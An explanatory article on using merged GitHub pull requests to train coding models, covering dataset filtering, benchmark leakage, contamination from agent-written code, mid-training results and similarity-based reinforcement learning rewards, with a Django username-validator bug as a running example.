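# Training Coding Models on Merged Pull Requests, and What Happens When Agents Wrote Them

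## What is a merged pull request, and why train a model on it?

A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a software project, submitted with a description so that others can discuss it before the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. If they accept it, they merge it, which makes the changes part of the project's code. Most public pull requests are on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects and their full history. Since 2025, developers of language models that write code have used merged pull requests as one of their main sources of training data, because each one pairs a stated problem with a change that the maintainers accepted. Over the same period, programs built on language models have begun to write pull requests themselves, and maintainers have merged many of them.

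### One bug, from report to merge

Django, a framework for building websites in Python, includes code that checks whether a new username contains only permitted characters. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Robert Grosse reported that the check accepted names ending in a line break. Django compared each name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, in which `^` marks the start of the text, the brackets list the permitted characters and `$` marks the end. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so "alice" followed by a line break passed the check. Grosse suggested using `\A` and `\Z` instead, which match only the true start and end of the text. He said he was not sure how to submit a patch officially.

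Another contributor, Ryan Schave, took over the report, and a patch followed. A reviewer named Tim pointed out that its tests did not cover a line break at the start of a name. The patch's author then confirmed that `^` and `\A` behave identically in this setting, restored `^` and kept `\Z`. The final change replaced `$` with `\Z` in two lines of one file, and the project closed the report as fixed.

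Most pull requests follow the steps described in GitHub's *About pull requests*. A contributor starts from a separate copy or branch of the repository (the project's files and their history), saves changes as commits, opens the pull request, and updates it as reviewers comment. Automated checks can run the project's tests against the proposed version. An outsider can work in a personal copy, or fork, without permission, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*; only the merge requires permission. Contributors can also link a pull request to an issue (a bug report or request). GitHub's *Merging a pull request* explains that the merge then closes the issue automatically. The link is valuable for building a training set because it connects the patch to the problem it was meant to solve.

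The finished record has several parts that a trainer can use separately or together.

| Part of the record | In the Django fix | Possible use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text | Grosse's report of the stray line break | The problem put to the model |
| Code before the change | Django's files with `$` still in both patterns | The material the model has to edit |
| Patch | Two lines, with `\Z` in place of `$` | The known solution, or reference patch |
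| Tests | A check that Django rejects a name ending in a line break | A score for the model's own attempts |
| Review comments | Tim's remark about tests and the reply on `^` | Examples of criticism and revision |
| Merge decision | Accepted | A label separating kept changes from refused ones |

Grosse's suggested pattern behaves the same as the merged one, although the text is different. The reference patch is therefore one of several correct answers, which matters a lot when a trainer scores a model's attempts against it.

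### What a merge certifies

A merge shows that someone with authority over the project accepted the change. Whether it shows anything more depends on the project's rules. By default, anyone with push access (the right to alter the repository) can merge a pull request at any time unless it conflicts with the existing code, according to an older edition of GitHub's *Merging a pull request*. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists optional settings that require a set number of approving reviews, or passing checks, before a merge. By default, these settings don't apply to administrators. Even a required check may not have passed, because GitHub also accepts a check with the status "skipped" or "neutral".

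Human review of merged pull requests is common but not universal. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed public repositories over time and found that about 14% of merged human pull requests had received no human review. For merged pull requests written by coding agents, the share was over 50% in mid-2025 and fell towards the human level by early 2026. They caution that some of their comparisons reverse depending on the definitions used. For example, agents' pull requests have a higher rate of independent review than human ones if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, but a lower rate if that developer counts as the author.

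Other counts differ widely. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers repositories with at least 500 stars and found that 1,249 of 11,048 closed agent pull requests, or about 11%, had no human comment. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Duma and colleagues in which most AI-generated pull requests received no human review. These figures may not conflict, because the first paper counts comments rather than reviews and covers only popular projects. But none of these counts justifies treating a merge as proof that somebody read the code carefully.

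A merge also doesn't establish that the code is right. Django's faulty pattern was part of the accepted code until Grosse noticed what it let through. Tests catch only the cases that somebody thought to write down, as Tim's remark about the leading line break illustrates. *Merged, Not Measured* cites an earlier study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge is weak evidence of the quality of the code that follows. It also cites research from before coding agents that traced merge decisions partly to the contributor's standing. In one study from 2021, projects merged 37% of pull requests from bots (automated accounts) and 73% of those from people. Some of that gap may reflect what the bots proposed, but when a trainer uses the merge as a quality label, the label reflects the reviewers' habits as well as their technical judgement.

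Finally, the code in a merged pull request was not necessarily written by a person. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of the agent-written pull requests in its sample. Of those accepted, 54.9% were merged as a single commit with no later revision on record, compared with 58.5% for human pull requests. This is a rough measure of how much people intervened, since a developer may have reworked the agent's code before committing it. Still, it means that a clean, quickly accepted patch looks much the same whether a person or an agent wrote it. The account name is also weak evidence of who wrote the code, because when a project combines a pull request's commits into one at the merge, GitHub credits the user who opened the pull request as the author, whatever tool they used.

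### Why changes teach something that files do not

Source code datasets for training have traditionally consisted of snapshots, which are copies of files at one moment. Nothing in a snapshot distinguishes sound code from code that somebody later had to fix.

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) measured how often this matters in The Stack v2, a large public collection built for training code models. They computed a fingerprint for each of its roughly 583 million distinct file versions and looked the fingerprints up in World of Code, an archive of the version histories of nearly all public open-source projects. If any project had later changed a file version, the archive held the newer version and the message its author wrote when saving it. They counted the change as a repair if the message contained words such as "fix" or "bug", and as a security repair if it contained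 a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a known security flaw.

About 17% of the file versions in the full collection had a newer version, and 17% of those updates were fixes. In the smallest, most heavily filtered edition, the shares were 10% and 14%, which comes to more than a million files with a known fix. That edition also contained 19,944 files with a known vulnerability that a later version addressed, covering 6,947 distinct CVE numbers. The median date of the updates was June 2020, about four years before the collection appeared.

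Only about one in 4,400 files in the edition is among the vulnerable ones, and the method for finding them is approximate. Jahanshahi and Mockus treat every file that a security fix touched as vulnerable, although a fix may well touch harmless files too, and they miss any fix whose message gives no CVE number. When they read 20 of the supposed bug fixes by hand, three were not clearly fixes. They also assume, without testing it, that flawed training code leads to flawed output. Their count does show that the builders of the collection included a good deal of code for which a fix was already public.

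Jahanshahi and Mockus's main remedy is to replace old versions with new ones. For the Django validator, that would put `\Z` into the training set in place of `$`. This is an improvement, but a model would see the correct line without any sign that the obvious alternative fails. The old and new versions together show that it fails, and the issue text explains why. Jahanshahi and Mockus also note that such fixes could be used to train models that specialise in repairs.

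There is also a practical reason to train on pull requests. Much of a programmer's work is changing existing code, which involves finding the right place among thousands of files, changing a few lines and leaving the rest alone. A patch, unlike a finished file, is an example of that work. Version history alone would supply the patches, but pull requests add the problem, the discussion, often the tests, and a decision by the people who had to maintain the code. Experiments are needed to determine how much each of these helps a model.

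### How training uses the record

Language models gain most of their general ability in pretraining, where they learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. That collection can include merged pull requests, but trainers mostly use them after pretraining.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs. In the Django case, the input might be Grosse's report and the old file, and the target output might be the merged patch. Training makes the model more likely to produce each piece of that patch when given that input, so the model also learns to produce any flaws in the patch.

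Mid-training comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. It resembles pretraining in scale and usually in method, but the trainer selects the data to build a particular ability. An archive of pull requests suits this stage once it is rewritten as long text documents, with the issue, code, comments and patch in order. The archive is large, and no one has to write new examples.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces several attempts at a problem instead of copying a given text. A scoring rule rates the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored higher. The score may come from running tests or from comparing an attempt with the reference patch. If it came from tests, Grosse's `\A` version and the merged `^` version would both get full marks.

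A coding agent is a language model that works on a repository over many steps, reading files, running commands, editing code and checking the results as it goes. Given the username bug, an agent might search for the validator, reproduce the fault, change the pattern and rerun the tests. The full record of those actions and their results is a trajectory, which can also be used as an example for SFT. A pull request mainly records the outcome. It usually omits what a human author searched for, tried and threw away before the first commit, so anyone who wants to train an agent has to get the intermediate steps another way.

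### The benchmark, and two kinds of contamination

Researchers have mostly judged such training by SWE-bench, a benchmark made from merged pull requests. It contains 2,294 GitHub issues (*Merged, Not Measured*) from 12 open-source Python repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while the others already pass and should keep passing. The resolve rate is the share of issues where the model's patch passes all the tests.

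SWE-bench Verified is a smaller set of 500 problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Experts reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three to each problem, and discarded those they found defective. The set became the usual benchmark. The best scores rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on it and advised other developers to do the same. Many of the problems that models still failed had faulty tests, and every frontier model OpenAI checked could recall details of some problems or their solutions. Resolve rates from 2024 and 2025 can still help compare a model before and after a particular kind of training, but they don't show what coding models can do now.

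The username bug is one of the 500 problems. In OpenAI's probe, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, received only the problem's identifier and returned the task description and the patch, including the new pattern and the line numbers. OpenAI calls this contamination. The more exact term is benchmark leakage, which means that test problems or their solutions are in the training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory.

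Agent-code contamination differs from leakage: it occurs when training data contains agent-written code that the trainer takes for human work. The Django patch is an example of leakage alone, since it predates coding agents. An agent's patch to an obscure project in 2026 may touch no benchmark and still enter a training set as an example of how people write software. Excluding the benchmark's problems and repositories prevents much of the leakage but does nothing about contamination. To address that, a trainer would have to know whether a person or an agent wrote each patch.

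In the Django case, a person found the bug, others wrote and criticised the fix, and the project accepted it. A model trained on that record learns from human work that humans had checked. A coding agent can now write the fix instead and leave a record with the same parts, including the merge. How does training on accepted patches written by a model affect the next model?

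## How is a raw archive of pull requests turned into training examples?

GitHub stores an issue and the pull request that resolves it as separate objects, and the code the contributor started from as a commit in the repository's history. A trainer has to combine these parts, put them in an order that a model can learn from, and discard the many records that have little to do with programming.

Two papers describe this process in unusual detail. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) uses data prepared mainly for reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how closely a model's patch resembles the merged one. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Clean-PR, a collection built for mid-training.

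### Recovering what the contributor saw

Wei and colleagues began with GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity, and took all events from 1 January 2015 to 31 August 2024. To get the code, they copied 4.6 million repositories with their full histories. They left out the repositories that SWE-bench uses.

Wei and colleagues then kept only merged pull requests, sorted the discussion of each one by time, and looked up the files it changed. They took the old version of those files from the merge base, which is the latest commit that the contributor's branch and the main branch have in common, and computed the complete patch from there to the contributor's last commit. A later version from the main branch could contain work the contributor never saw. For example, if a contributor starts a branch on Monday and other people change the same file on the main branch before the merge on Friday, Friday's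 file includes their changes. Wei and colleagues also searched each record for references to issues and attached the issues they found. This gave them 24 million pull requests.

At this stage, each example contained only the files that the contributor had changed, which gave away where the fix belonged. In early experiments, models trained on such examples edited every file they were shown. To address this, Wei and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to list relevant files that each pull request had left unchanged, and added them to the example.

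Zhu and colleagues had a similar problem and dealt with it later, during fine-tuning. They collected files and code regions that another model had wrongly marked as needing changes, mixed them with the correct ones, and trained their own model not to edit the incorrect ones. This raised its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 27.4% to 30.6%.

In the last step, Wei and colleagues removed pull requests that looked like the work of bots, those with no changes, and those with extremely large changes (some contributors had uploaded whole directories of data by mistake). They also removed pull requests whose patches consisted entirely of changes that teach little, such as version updates or edits to a lock file, which is a generated list of the exact package versions a project uses. This left about 11 million pull requests. They said they aimed to keep as many good examples as possible and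 accept some noise. For reinforcement learning, they chose a narrower set of pull requests that each had a linked issue describing a bug and a patch that changed program files.

### What Clean-PR removes

Zhu and colleagues filtered much harder. They collected 16.4 million pull requests from 274,000 repositories and kept fewer than one in five.

| Category | Pull requests | Share of the raw collection |
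|---|---|---|
| No changes to core source files | 6,245,784 | 38.1% |
| Suspected bot activity | 4,112,501 | 25.1% |
| Unmerged or not approved | 4,016,574 | 24.5% |
| Original file or patch missing | 2,241,453 | 13.7% |
| Patch failed validation | 675,825 | 4.1% |
| Clean | 3,050,939 | 18.6% |

The five noise categories overlap. For example, a bot's pull request may also be unmerged. The category counts add up to 17.3 million, but only 13.4 million pull requests were noisy, so readers can't work out from the table how many pull requests any single filter removed on its own.

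Under the detailed rules, a pull request meets the merge requirement if its status is "merged" or "approved", so the collection may include some that reviewers approved but nobody merged.

Zhu and colleagues filter pull requests by file type, using a separate list of permitted types for each of 12 programming languages. A Python pull request has to change at least one Python file, and the whole pull request is discarded if any other file it changes is not of a permitted type, such as documentation or configuration. JavaScript isn't on the Python list, so a pull request that changes both a Python server and the JavaScript in its web pages is discarded. This makes the data tidier but leaves fewer changes that span languages, which are a normal part of programming.

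Three further cuts produced the training set. A limit of five core files per pull request left 2.75 million pull requests, and limits on format and length left 2.59 million. Zhu and colleagues then capped each repository at 2,000 pull requests, chosen at random, leaving 2.02 million. The cap is meant to keep the habits of a few very active projects from dominating the training data. It is generous, since the average repository in the final set contributes about 45 pull requests.

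Together these cuts removed about a third of the pull requests but more than 60% of the text, which fell from 46.4 billion to 17.7 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). The remaining examples are mostly small repairs, and the average example changes 1.7 files.

### Who counts as a bot

Both teams identify bots by matching text. Wei and colleagues remove a pull request if its title, description or username contains any of five strings: "[bot]", "dependabot", "renovate", "bump" or "automerge". Dependabot and Renovate are services that update the outside packages a project relies on, and "bump" is the usual word for raising a version number. This rule also removes pull requests by people who happen to write "bump" in a description, and it misses bots whose usernames and text contain none of the strings.

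Zhu and colleagues look at the username. They treat an account as a bot if its name:

- ends in "bot" (they also list "_bot" and "-bot", which the shorter pattern already covers);
- begins with "bot"; or
- matches "dependabot", "renovate", "github-actions", "travis-ci", "circleci", "coveralls", "auto" or "automated".

They exclude pull requests that such accounts created or where all the activity came from them. Separate rules remove pull requests whose titles contain "bump", "dependencies", "dependency", "depend" or "release", or whose descriptions contain "qwiet", a sign of an automated security scan. Titles must have at least 10 characters and descriptions more than 20.

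If applied literally, the username patterns would flag a person called Talbot as a bot. They would also miss some accounts ending in "[bot]", the suffix GitHub gives to automated apps, because the last character is a bracket. Whether that happens in practice depends on how the collection stores the names. Neither team's rule examines the code, so an agent-written patch passes if a person submitted it under their own name and described it in ordinary words.

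### Turning a patch into something a model can write

Programmers usually store a patch as a diff, which lists removed and added lines and gives their position by line number. Language models don't reliably produce exact line numbers, so many coding systems use search/replace blocks, in which the model quotes a piece of the existing file and then writes its replacement. Zhu and colleagues converted every patch in Clean-PR to this form.

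The quoted piece has to occur exactly once in the file, or the edit would be ambiguous. The username bug in Django shows how that works, although Clean-PR itself leaves Django out because SWE-bench uses it. The faulty pattern appears twice in the file, once in a validator for ASCII usernames and once in a validator for Unicode ones. Quoting the faulty line alone would match both. Adding the line below doesn't help, because both validators continue in the same way. Adding the line above settles it, since that line names the validator. The first edit therefore has a search block of three lines:

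```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
    message = _(
=======
class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
    message = _(
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

A program does the conversion in three steps. First, it applies the original diff to the old file to get the new one, and discards the pull request if the diff doesn't fit. It then compares the two files and widens the quoted text around each edit, a line at a time, until that text is unique. Finally, as a round-trip check, it applies the finished blocks to the old file by plain text replacement and keeps the example only if the result is bit-for-bit identical to the new file.

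This check guarantees that the example reproduces what the project accepted. It doesn't run the code, so a merged patch with a bug also passes.

### Why the issue text matters

Contributors tend to write the description of a pull request once they know the solution, so a model trained on it would learn to write patches from hints it won't have when it is deployed. The description is also often as short as "Fixes #123". The linked issue usually describes the problem as a user encountered it. Zhu and colleagues search the title and description for a number after a hash sign or after words such as "fixes" and "closes", and add the title and text of every issue they find to the training example.

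Wei and colleagues use the issue itself as the task in reinforcement learning. They also arranged their larger archive as dialogues for mid-training. If a pull request has an issue, the user's part of the dialogue contains the issue and the code, and the model learns to produce the pull request's description and commits. If there is no issue, the description replaces it as the problem statement.

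Matching issue numbers can link a pull request to the wrong issue, since people also mention issues they aren't fixing. To guard against this, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check whether each linked issue fit the patch when they assembled 12.1 million merged pull requests at NVIDIA for *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*.

### Fine-tuning on merged patches

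Wei and colleagues also used merged pull requests for SFT, as a comparison for their main method. A merged patch doesn't include the reasoning behind it, so they gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct the issue and the merged patch and prompted it to write reasoning followed by an edit. They kept the edits that were correctly formatted and matched the files, and trained the same model on these examples mixed with general coding and conversation data.

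Training raised the model's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 5.4% to 29.6% when it was told which files needed changing. Much of this gain may come from learning the required edit format, which only 12.2% of the model's edits followed before training, compared with 96.2% afterwards. The untrained model reached 16.6% when it produced 20 answers to each problem and a majority vote chose among the well-formed ones. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the merged patches, because the training mix contained so much else.

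Their mid-training experiment has a similar limitation. They trained a small, 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 billion tokens of pull request data, mixed in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data during the last tenth of the run, and then fine-tuned the model separately. It resolved 31.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a high score for its size in early 2025. They reported no results for a model with the same fine-tuning but without the pull request data, so how much that data contributed to the score is unknown.

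### How much Clean-PR gained

Zhu and colleagues ran a better controlled test. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Base, a 32-billion-parameter code model, on Clean-PR, then fine-tuned it on about 75,000 examples of finding the right file, finding the right place in it, and writing the edit. In the evaluation, the model followed the same three steps in a fixed order. It resolved 24.3% of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem subset of SWE-bench, and 30.6% of SWE-bench Verified.

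The headline gains of 13.6 and 12.3 percentage points compare the finished model with Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, which was trained on neither Clean-PR nor the later fine-tuning examples. A more informative baseline is the same base model with only the fine-tuning, which scored 11.3% and 17.6%. Mid-training added 13.0 points to those scores on both benchmarks. This baseline was also trained on some pull request data, because the fine-tuning examples came from smaller sets of real fixes.

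A small part of the gain came from better formatting, which allowed more edits to be applied. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of valid patches rose from 81.8% to 95.2%. If the additional valid patches had succeeded at the old rate, the score would have reached only about 20.5%.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the data while keeping the later training the same. The results on SWE-bench Verified were as follows.

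| Mid-training data | Edit format | Issue text | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 17.6% |
| Older recipe, all languages | Diff | No | 20.4% |
| Clean-PR, Python only | Diff | Yes | 24.4% |
| Clean-PR, Python only | Search/replace | No | 25.7% |
| Clean-PR, Python only | Search/replace | Yes | 27.8% |
| Clean-PR, all languages | Search/replace | Yes | 30.6% |

On the Python data, search/replace blocks added 3.4 points and issue text added 2.1. The older recipe follows StarCoder2, an earlier open code model, and uses almost as many tokens as the full Clean-PR set, so the 10-point gap between them can't be due to the amount of data. Zhu and colleagues point to the edit format, the stricter file filter and the issue text, but the cause is hard to isolate because the older recipe also samples repositories differently. It keeps only about 100 pull requests from each of the largest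 repositories, while Clean-PR keeps up to 2,000.

The gain was smaller, at 5.2 points, when the model worked as an agent. After fine-tuning on 491 successful trajectories, the model with Clean-PR resolved 24.7% of SWE-bench Verified, and the model without it resolved 19.5%. Clean-PR may have helped more in the fixed three-step procedure partly because its examples have the same format as the edits in that procedure.

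### Does the gain survive stronger fine-tuning?

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes a larger collection designed for agents. It has two parts, which include only merged pull requests and exclude "bot-created" ones, though the paper gives no rule for identifying these. The general part contains 4 million pull requests from the 10,000 most-starred repositories. The Python part contains 6 million pull requests that each change one to five Python files, drawn from about 740,000 repositories.

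Each example gives the issue first, then the full text of the files to be changed, then the edits, which is the order in which an agent would work. In the Python part, a large language model also adds a summary before the edits and rewrites unhelpful commit messages such as "fix", so these examples contain model-written text even where a person wrote all the code.

The experiments measured the effect of training on this collection before two kinds of fine-tuning. The weaker used a small public set of agent trajectories (0.11 billion tokens), and the stronger used 0.7 billion tokens of trajectories in which another model had passed the tests. The table lists these results and those of the other two teams, all as resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified. Each row compares models that had the same later training.

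| Experiment | Without mid-training | With mid-training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 32B, fixed steps | 17.6% | 30.6% | 13.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 32B, agent | 19.5% | 24.7% | 5.2 |
| *daVinci-Dev*, 32B, weaker fine-tuning | 34.8% | 39.5% | 4.7 |
| *daVinci-Dev*, 72B, weaker fine-tuning | 38.0% | 46.4% | 8.4 |
| *daVinci-Dev*, 32B, stronger fine-tuning | 53.0% | 54.1% | 1.1 |
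| *daVinci-Dev*, 72B, stronger fine-tuning | 56.6% | 58.2% | 1.6 |
| Singhal and colleagues, 30B, 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning | 59.7% | 60.5% | 0.8 |

The gain shrinks as the later training gets stronger. Comparisons between teams are rough because their models, data and test procedures differ. But *daVinci-Dev* compares runs in which only the fine-tuning changes, and the gain for the 72B model drops from 8.4 points to 1.6 with the stronger fine-tuning. When the stronger fine-tuning followed, training on the Python part alone (41.9 billion tokens) made almost no difference, as the 72B model scored 56.5% with it and 56.6% without.

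The row for Singhal and colleagues is less specific to pull requests because their mid-training data also included whole repositories, build logs and repeated pretraining text, although pull requests were the largest part. The 0.8-point gain is weak evidence, since they treat a difference of about one point between two of their own starting models as normal variation. When they added agent trajectories, which they limit to at most 15% of the data, the score rose by another 3.0 points.

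In an earlier project, *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a 72B model's score rose steadily as they increased mid-training from 50 billion to about 150 billion tokens, with the same light fine-tuning each time. It is easy to credit pull requests with too much of this gain, because the full mix included 20 billion tokens of synthetic reasoning and agent-style data, repeated four times. More than half of the mid-training tokens therefore did not come directly from pull requests.

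Without any later fine-tuning, a 72B model in *daVinci-Dev* scored 47.1% when mid-trained only on agent trajectories and 54.8% when Python pull requests were added. This seems to be clearer evidence for training on pull requests, but the second model was also trained on ten times as many tokens, and the experiment had no control trained on the same amount of other code.

The effect on general programming ability varies too. Clean-PR raised its model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, from 54.1% to 59.8%, while the older recipe lowered it to 47.6%. Wei and colleagues saw a decline in general ability after a much longer training run. The format and mix of the examples seem to matter here as much as the pull requests.

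## How can a model be rewarded for a fix without running the code?

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score a model's attempts. Running the project's tests takes a working copy of the project with the right versions of its dependencies, which a pull request doesn't include. SWE-RL, published by Wei and colleagues in February 2025, avoids this setup by comparing the text of each attempt with the text of the merged patch.

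### The prompt and the score

Each prompt contains an issue and the full text of the changed files and of the related ones that Wei and colleagues had added. The instructions are to think at length, locate the bug and then write search/replace edits. The model has to find the faulty lines but doesn't have to search the repository for the right files. It answers once and can't open another file or run anything first.

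The model writes 16 answers to each problem. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. For any other answer, a program converts the edits into a patch and measures its similarity to the reference patch on a scale from 0 to 1.

The measure is SequenceMatcher, a tool in Python's standard library. It finds the longest run of characters that two texts share, then does the same with the text on either side of that run, and continues until nothing matches. If M is the total number of matched characters and T is the number of characters in both texts together, then

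$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0. Suppose the merged fix is the single line `return x >= 0`, which has 13 characters including spaces.

| Attempt | Correct? | M | T | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return x >= 0` | Yes | 13 | 26 | 26/26 = 1.00 |
| `return x > 0` | No, it fails when x is 0 | 12 | 25 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| `return not x < 0` | Yes, for integers | 11 | 29 | 22/29 = 0.76 |

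The wrong line scores much higher than the correct one in the last row, because it differs from the reference by only one character and the measure doesn't take into account what the code does. Scores for real patches would often be closer together, because patches are longer than this one-line example and two attempts that edit the same place share a lot of text whatever they change there.

Grosse's version of the Django fix has the same problem on a smaller scale. Taken alone, his pattern `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z` scores only 0.88 against the merged `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`.

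### How the scores change the model

A similarity of 0.76 may be excellent for one issue and poor for another, because some fixes are much easier to reproduce than others. Wei and colleagues therefore used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm from 2024 that compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same problem. If attempt *i* receives the reward $R_i$, its advantage is

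$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards are spread. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a group has four attempts, three with the wrong line from the table and one with the correct `return not x < 0`. The mean reward is about 0.91. The wrong attempts each get an advantage of +0.58, and the correct one gets −1.73, so training pushes the model away from the only working fix. A smaller gap between the two scores would not help, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales the rewards. Scores of 0.96 and 0.95 would produce the same advantages.

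The full objective also limits how far the model can move:

$$J = \text{average over } i \text{ of } \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt *i* under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio within a narrow band around 1, so raising the probability of a good attempt past that band in one update brings no further gain. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's output has drifted from a fixed reference model's, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

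The procedure doesn't require the reference patch to be good or human-written. If a coding agent wrote the patch, the same updates would make the model's code more like that agent's.

### How well it worked

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for 1,600 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step. The trained model resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, the best published result at the time for a model with under 100 billion parameters. Systems built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger commercial model, had reached up to 53.0%.

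Although training ran no code, the 41.0% result depended on running a lot of it during evaluation. For each issue, the model wrote 500 patches, as well as tests meant to reproduce the bug. A program ran the patches against the project's existing tests and kept those that broke the fewest tests. It then grouped patches that passed the same reproduction tests, scored each group by multiplying the number of patches by the square of the number of tests passed, and submitted one patch from the highest-scoring group.

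With 20 patches per issue instead of 500, the score was 33.6%. It rose to 40.0% with 160 and then levelled off.

Given the right files and a single attempt, the SWE-RL model resolved 34.8% of the issues, compared with 29.6% for Wei and colleagues' fine-tuned model. The original Llama model resolved 5.4%, so most of the improvement was possible without reinforcement learning. Better formatting can't explain the remaining 5.2 points, or 26 of the 500 problems, because the fine-tuned model produced valid edits slightly more often than the SWE-RL model. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two models were also trained with different amounts of computation and different additional data.

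Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for an exact match with the reference patch and 0 for any other correctly formatted answer. The model learned the edit format about as well as before, but it learned less about repairing code. Its average reward was still close to zero at the end of training because it almost never reproduced a patch exactly. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's mean, so when all 16 attempts score 0, training doesn't favor any of them. Partial credit for similar text is crude, but it lets the model learn from attempts that don't match the patch exactly.

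### Did the training improve general reasoning?

Wei and colleagues tested the model on five kinds of task it had not been trained on. They report that reinforcement learning improved its general reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning made the model worse on average. The scores below are percentages.

| Task and benchmark | Original Llama | Fine-tuned | SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
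| Using code libraries (BigCodeBench-Hard, two versions) | 28.4 / 29.1 | 25.7 / 24.3 | 28.4 / 29.1 |
| Predicting a program's input (CRUXEval-I) | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics, strict answer format (MATH) | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, lenient answer format (MATH) | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

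The SWE-RL model never scores below the original, which is a good result for training on such a narrow task, but the gains are uneven. Its scores for using libraries didn't change, and most of the improvement in mathematics came from following the required answer format. When the graders also accepted another common format, the mathematics gain fell from 10.5 points to 2.8.

Whether fine-tuning hurts the model also depends on that format. With the five kinds of task weighted equally, the fine-tuned model is 1.3 points worse than the original on the strict mathematics score but 0.7 points better on the lenient one. The table supports the modest claim that training on bug fixes didn't damage the model's other abilities and improved some of them.

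### The case for avoiding execution

Wei and colleagues list several limits of their method. The reward measures how similar the text is rather than whether the code behaves the same way, which may make the model less likely to try other correct solutions. The model works in separate, fixed stages and can't learn from the results of its own actions. It also needs many attempts per issue to reach its best score, which takes a lot of computing time for projects with slow tests.

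In return, the method can use any merged pull request with a linked issue and a readable patch. Test-based training usually runs each attempt in Docker, which packages a program in a container with everything it needs to run. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of NVIDIA models, says the largest training sets built this way have around 10,000 problems because so many containers are hard to manage. Many old projects also no longer build, often because a package they depend on has changed or disappeared. Comparing patches as text requires no containers or working builds, and it takes almost no computing time.

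SWE-RL trained its model on at most 51,200 problems (32 per step for 1,600 steps), less than half a percent of the 11 million pull requests that Wei and colleagues had collected. Whether the method would keep improving with millions of problems is an open question.

### Asking a model whether two patches match

A language model can compare the patches, which keeps the convenience of SWE-RL but fixes its main flaw. *Nemotron-Cascade* gives the attempt and the reference patch to Kimi-Dev-72B, the model from Yang and colleagues' project, and asks it whether the two patches are equivalent. The reward is the probability it assigns to "yes". An attempt identical to the reference gets 1, unchanged code gets 0 and an unreadable patch gets −1.

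The report compares this reward with SWE-RL's text-similarity reward by training the same 14-billion-parameter model with each. The table gives resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over four attempts.

| Reward | Given the right files | Given four files found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Text similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Text similarity, with scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.8% | 41.6% |
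| Judgement by a language model | 43.0% | 42.3% |

The judge did better than plain text similarity, but only by 0.4 and 1.1 points. *Nemotron-Cascade* also concludes that text similarity scores below 0.5 are unreliable, since ignoring them helped. That gain was 0.2 and 0.4 points, or one or two problems out of 500, so it is weak evidence. More surprisingly, the flaw in text similarity seems to have done little harm. Correct but differently worded fixes may have been rare among the model's attempts, or the model may have mostly learned to edit the right place, which both rewards encourage.

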